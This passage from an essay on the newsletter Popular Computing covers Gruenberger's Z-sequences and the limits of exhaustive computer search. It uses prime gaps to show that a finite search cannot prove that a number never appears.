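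The newsletter's candidate was the Z-sequence, an endless list of whole numbers that a fixed rule produces. Gruenberger gave Z-sequences five pages of the September 1976 issue, at least a quarter of it if the issue was the usual length, and returned to them fourteen months later. The staff wrote that successive values "seem unpredictable" and jump around, "but not too wildly", and that every integer turns up eventually except a few, such as 245, 449, 569, 575 and 903.

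A computer can look for missing numbers in any sequence like this by keeping a table with one empty space for each number of interest, say from 1 to 1,000. The program then does the following:

1. Work out the next term of the sequence.
2. If the term is in the table's range and its space is empty, write down the term's position in the sequence.
3. Go back to the first step, and stop when the machine time runs out.

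The spaces still empty at the end show which numbers have not appeared. Each step is trivial, but the work is hopeless by hand because there may be millions of steps and no obvious way to skip any.

But an empty space doesn't prove that a number never appears, because the number may come up one term after the program stops. MathWorks asks its solvers to find the first position of any given number in the Z-sequence, "including the five numbers above", which makes sense only if those five eventually appear. If they do, the staff were wrong to conclude that the numbers were missing from the sequence when their search had only stopped too early to find them.

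The gaps between successive prime numbers show how easy this mistake is to make. Every gap after the first is even, and the small ones appear early, with 2 between 3 and 5, 4 between 7 and 11, and 6 between 23 and 29. But the gaps do not first appear in order of size. A gap of 14 occurs after 113, before any gap of 10 or 12. The first gap of 16 is between 1,831 and 1,847. Someone who had checked every number up to 1,800 would have found a gap as large as 34, between 1,327 and 1,361, but none of 16, and might wrongly have listed 16 as an exception.

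In the Z-sequence problem, running the program longer can remove a number from the list of exceptions but can't prove that a number belongs there. Somebody has to prove that from the rule itself. The computer was the best tool for the first task, but for the second it could only narrow down which numbers were worth thinking about.

*Popular Computing* favored this kind of search, which is a little surprising because in his 1962 essay Gruenberger disliked the idea of a machine finding a line of poetry by comparing it with every line in the library. But in the essay he wanted machines to duplicate something people do, and people don't find poetry that way. *Popular Computing* instead looked for problems that people could not do without the machine, and exhaustive search was often their whole appeal.
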